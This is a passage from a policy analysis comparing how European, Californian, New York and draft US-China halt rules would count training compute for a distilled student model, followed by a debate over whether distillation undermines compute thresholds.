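| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and the authorities may monitor it |
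| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Above $10^{23}$, for a model that has already been pretrained | Banned |

In the example, the student and each of the ten teachers take $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so inspectors would have to approve all 11 runs. If the student were a model from before the agreement, its training would exceed the $10^{23}$ limit and be illegal. The draft is less clear about a student pretrained after the agreement. Its definitions apply the $10^{23}$ limit to any training after pretraining, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for older models.

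The draft's definitions and its article on training do not mention distillation, but several other provisions could apply to it. A developer seeking approval must give inspectors all the training code and data, which would include text generated by the teachers. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft names "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, but lets a technical body decide what goes on the list. That body could also pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities, or propose lower limits.

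The draft might make it illegal to develop new distillation methods, because it restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build general-purpose systems. It does not specify how large a reduction would count as dramatic.

The next table compares what each approach would count in the example.

| Approach | Compute counted | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
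| European guidelines, private text | $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Probably $6 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Draft halt | $6 \times 10^{23}$ for the student | $10^{24}$ |
| Everything, including the teachers | $6.62 \times 10^{24}$ | |

Of these approaches, only the draft halt has a threshold between the student's own compute and the full total. For a student of this size, adding the teachers' training would therefore change the outcome only under the draft halt.

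### Whether distillation weakens compute limits

Critics of compute thresholds argue that distillation weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways a model can reach comparable capability with substantially less compute. It also cites Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

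Some supporters of a halt share part of this concern. Barnett (2026), who also helped write the draft agreement, argues in *The Closing Window* that a threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a run of $10^{24}$ operations a year from now could achieve what takes between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $6 \times 10^{25}$ today. Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and probably restrict research as well.

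Heim and Koessler are more confident in thresholds. They argue that the limit is hard to get around because a developer who cuts a model's training compute will generally end up with a less capable model. By this argument, a distilled student still needs compute for its own training, however good its teachers are. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as gradual, so regulators can respond by updating the threshold.

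But their argument assumes a fixed network design and training method, and distillation changes the method. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much compute distillation saves. In the pretraining experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, students whose teacher already existed needed roughly half to three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training. This 1.3- to 2-fold reduction is smaller than one year of progress, even at the low end of Barnett's range. Distillation of this kind would weaken a threshold, but more slowly than the general trend does.

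The savings may be larger when a pretrained model learns a specific skill. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would still count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and many developers may fine-tune the same model. They recommend testing the improved model's abilities directly. Their figures date from 2024, before the specialist-based training of 2026, so the share of compute used after pretraining may now be higher.

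The two sides also want thresholds for different purposes. Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter to identify models for closer testing, and accept that it is a crude measure of risk. A halt depends much more on the threshold, because it has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They therefore set their limit slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, to allow for gains in training efficiency.

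Adding the teachers' compute to the student's would account more fully for what went into the student, but the total would be harder to calculate because developers may not know how much compute went into another company's model. The same teacher's training would also be counted again for every student. And the total would be a poor measure of the student's abilities, since a student can learn very little from a teacher that took a lot of compute to train.
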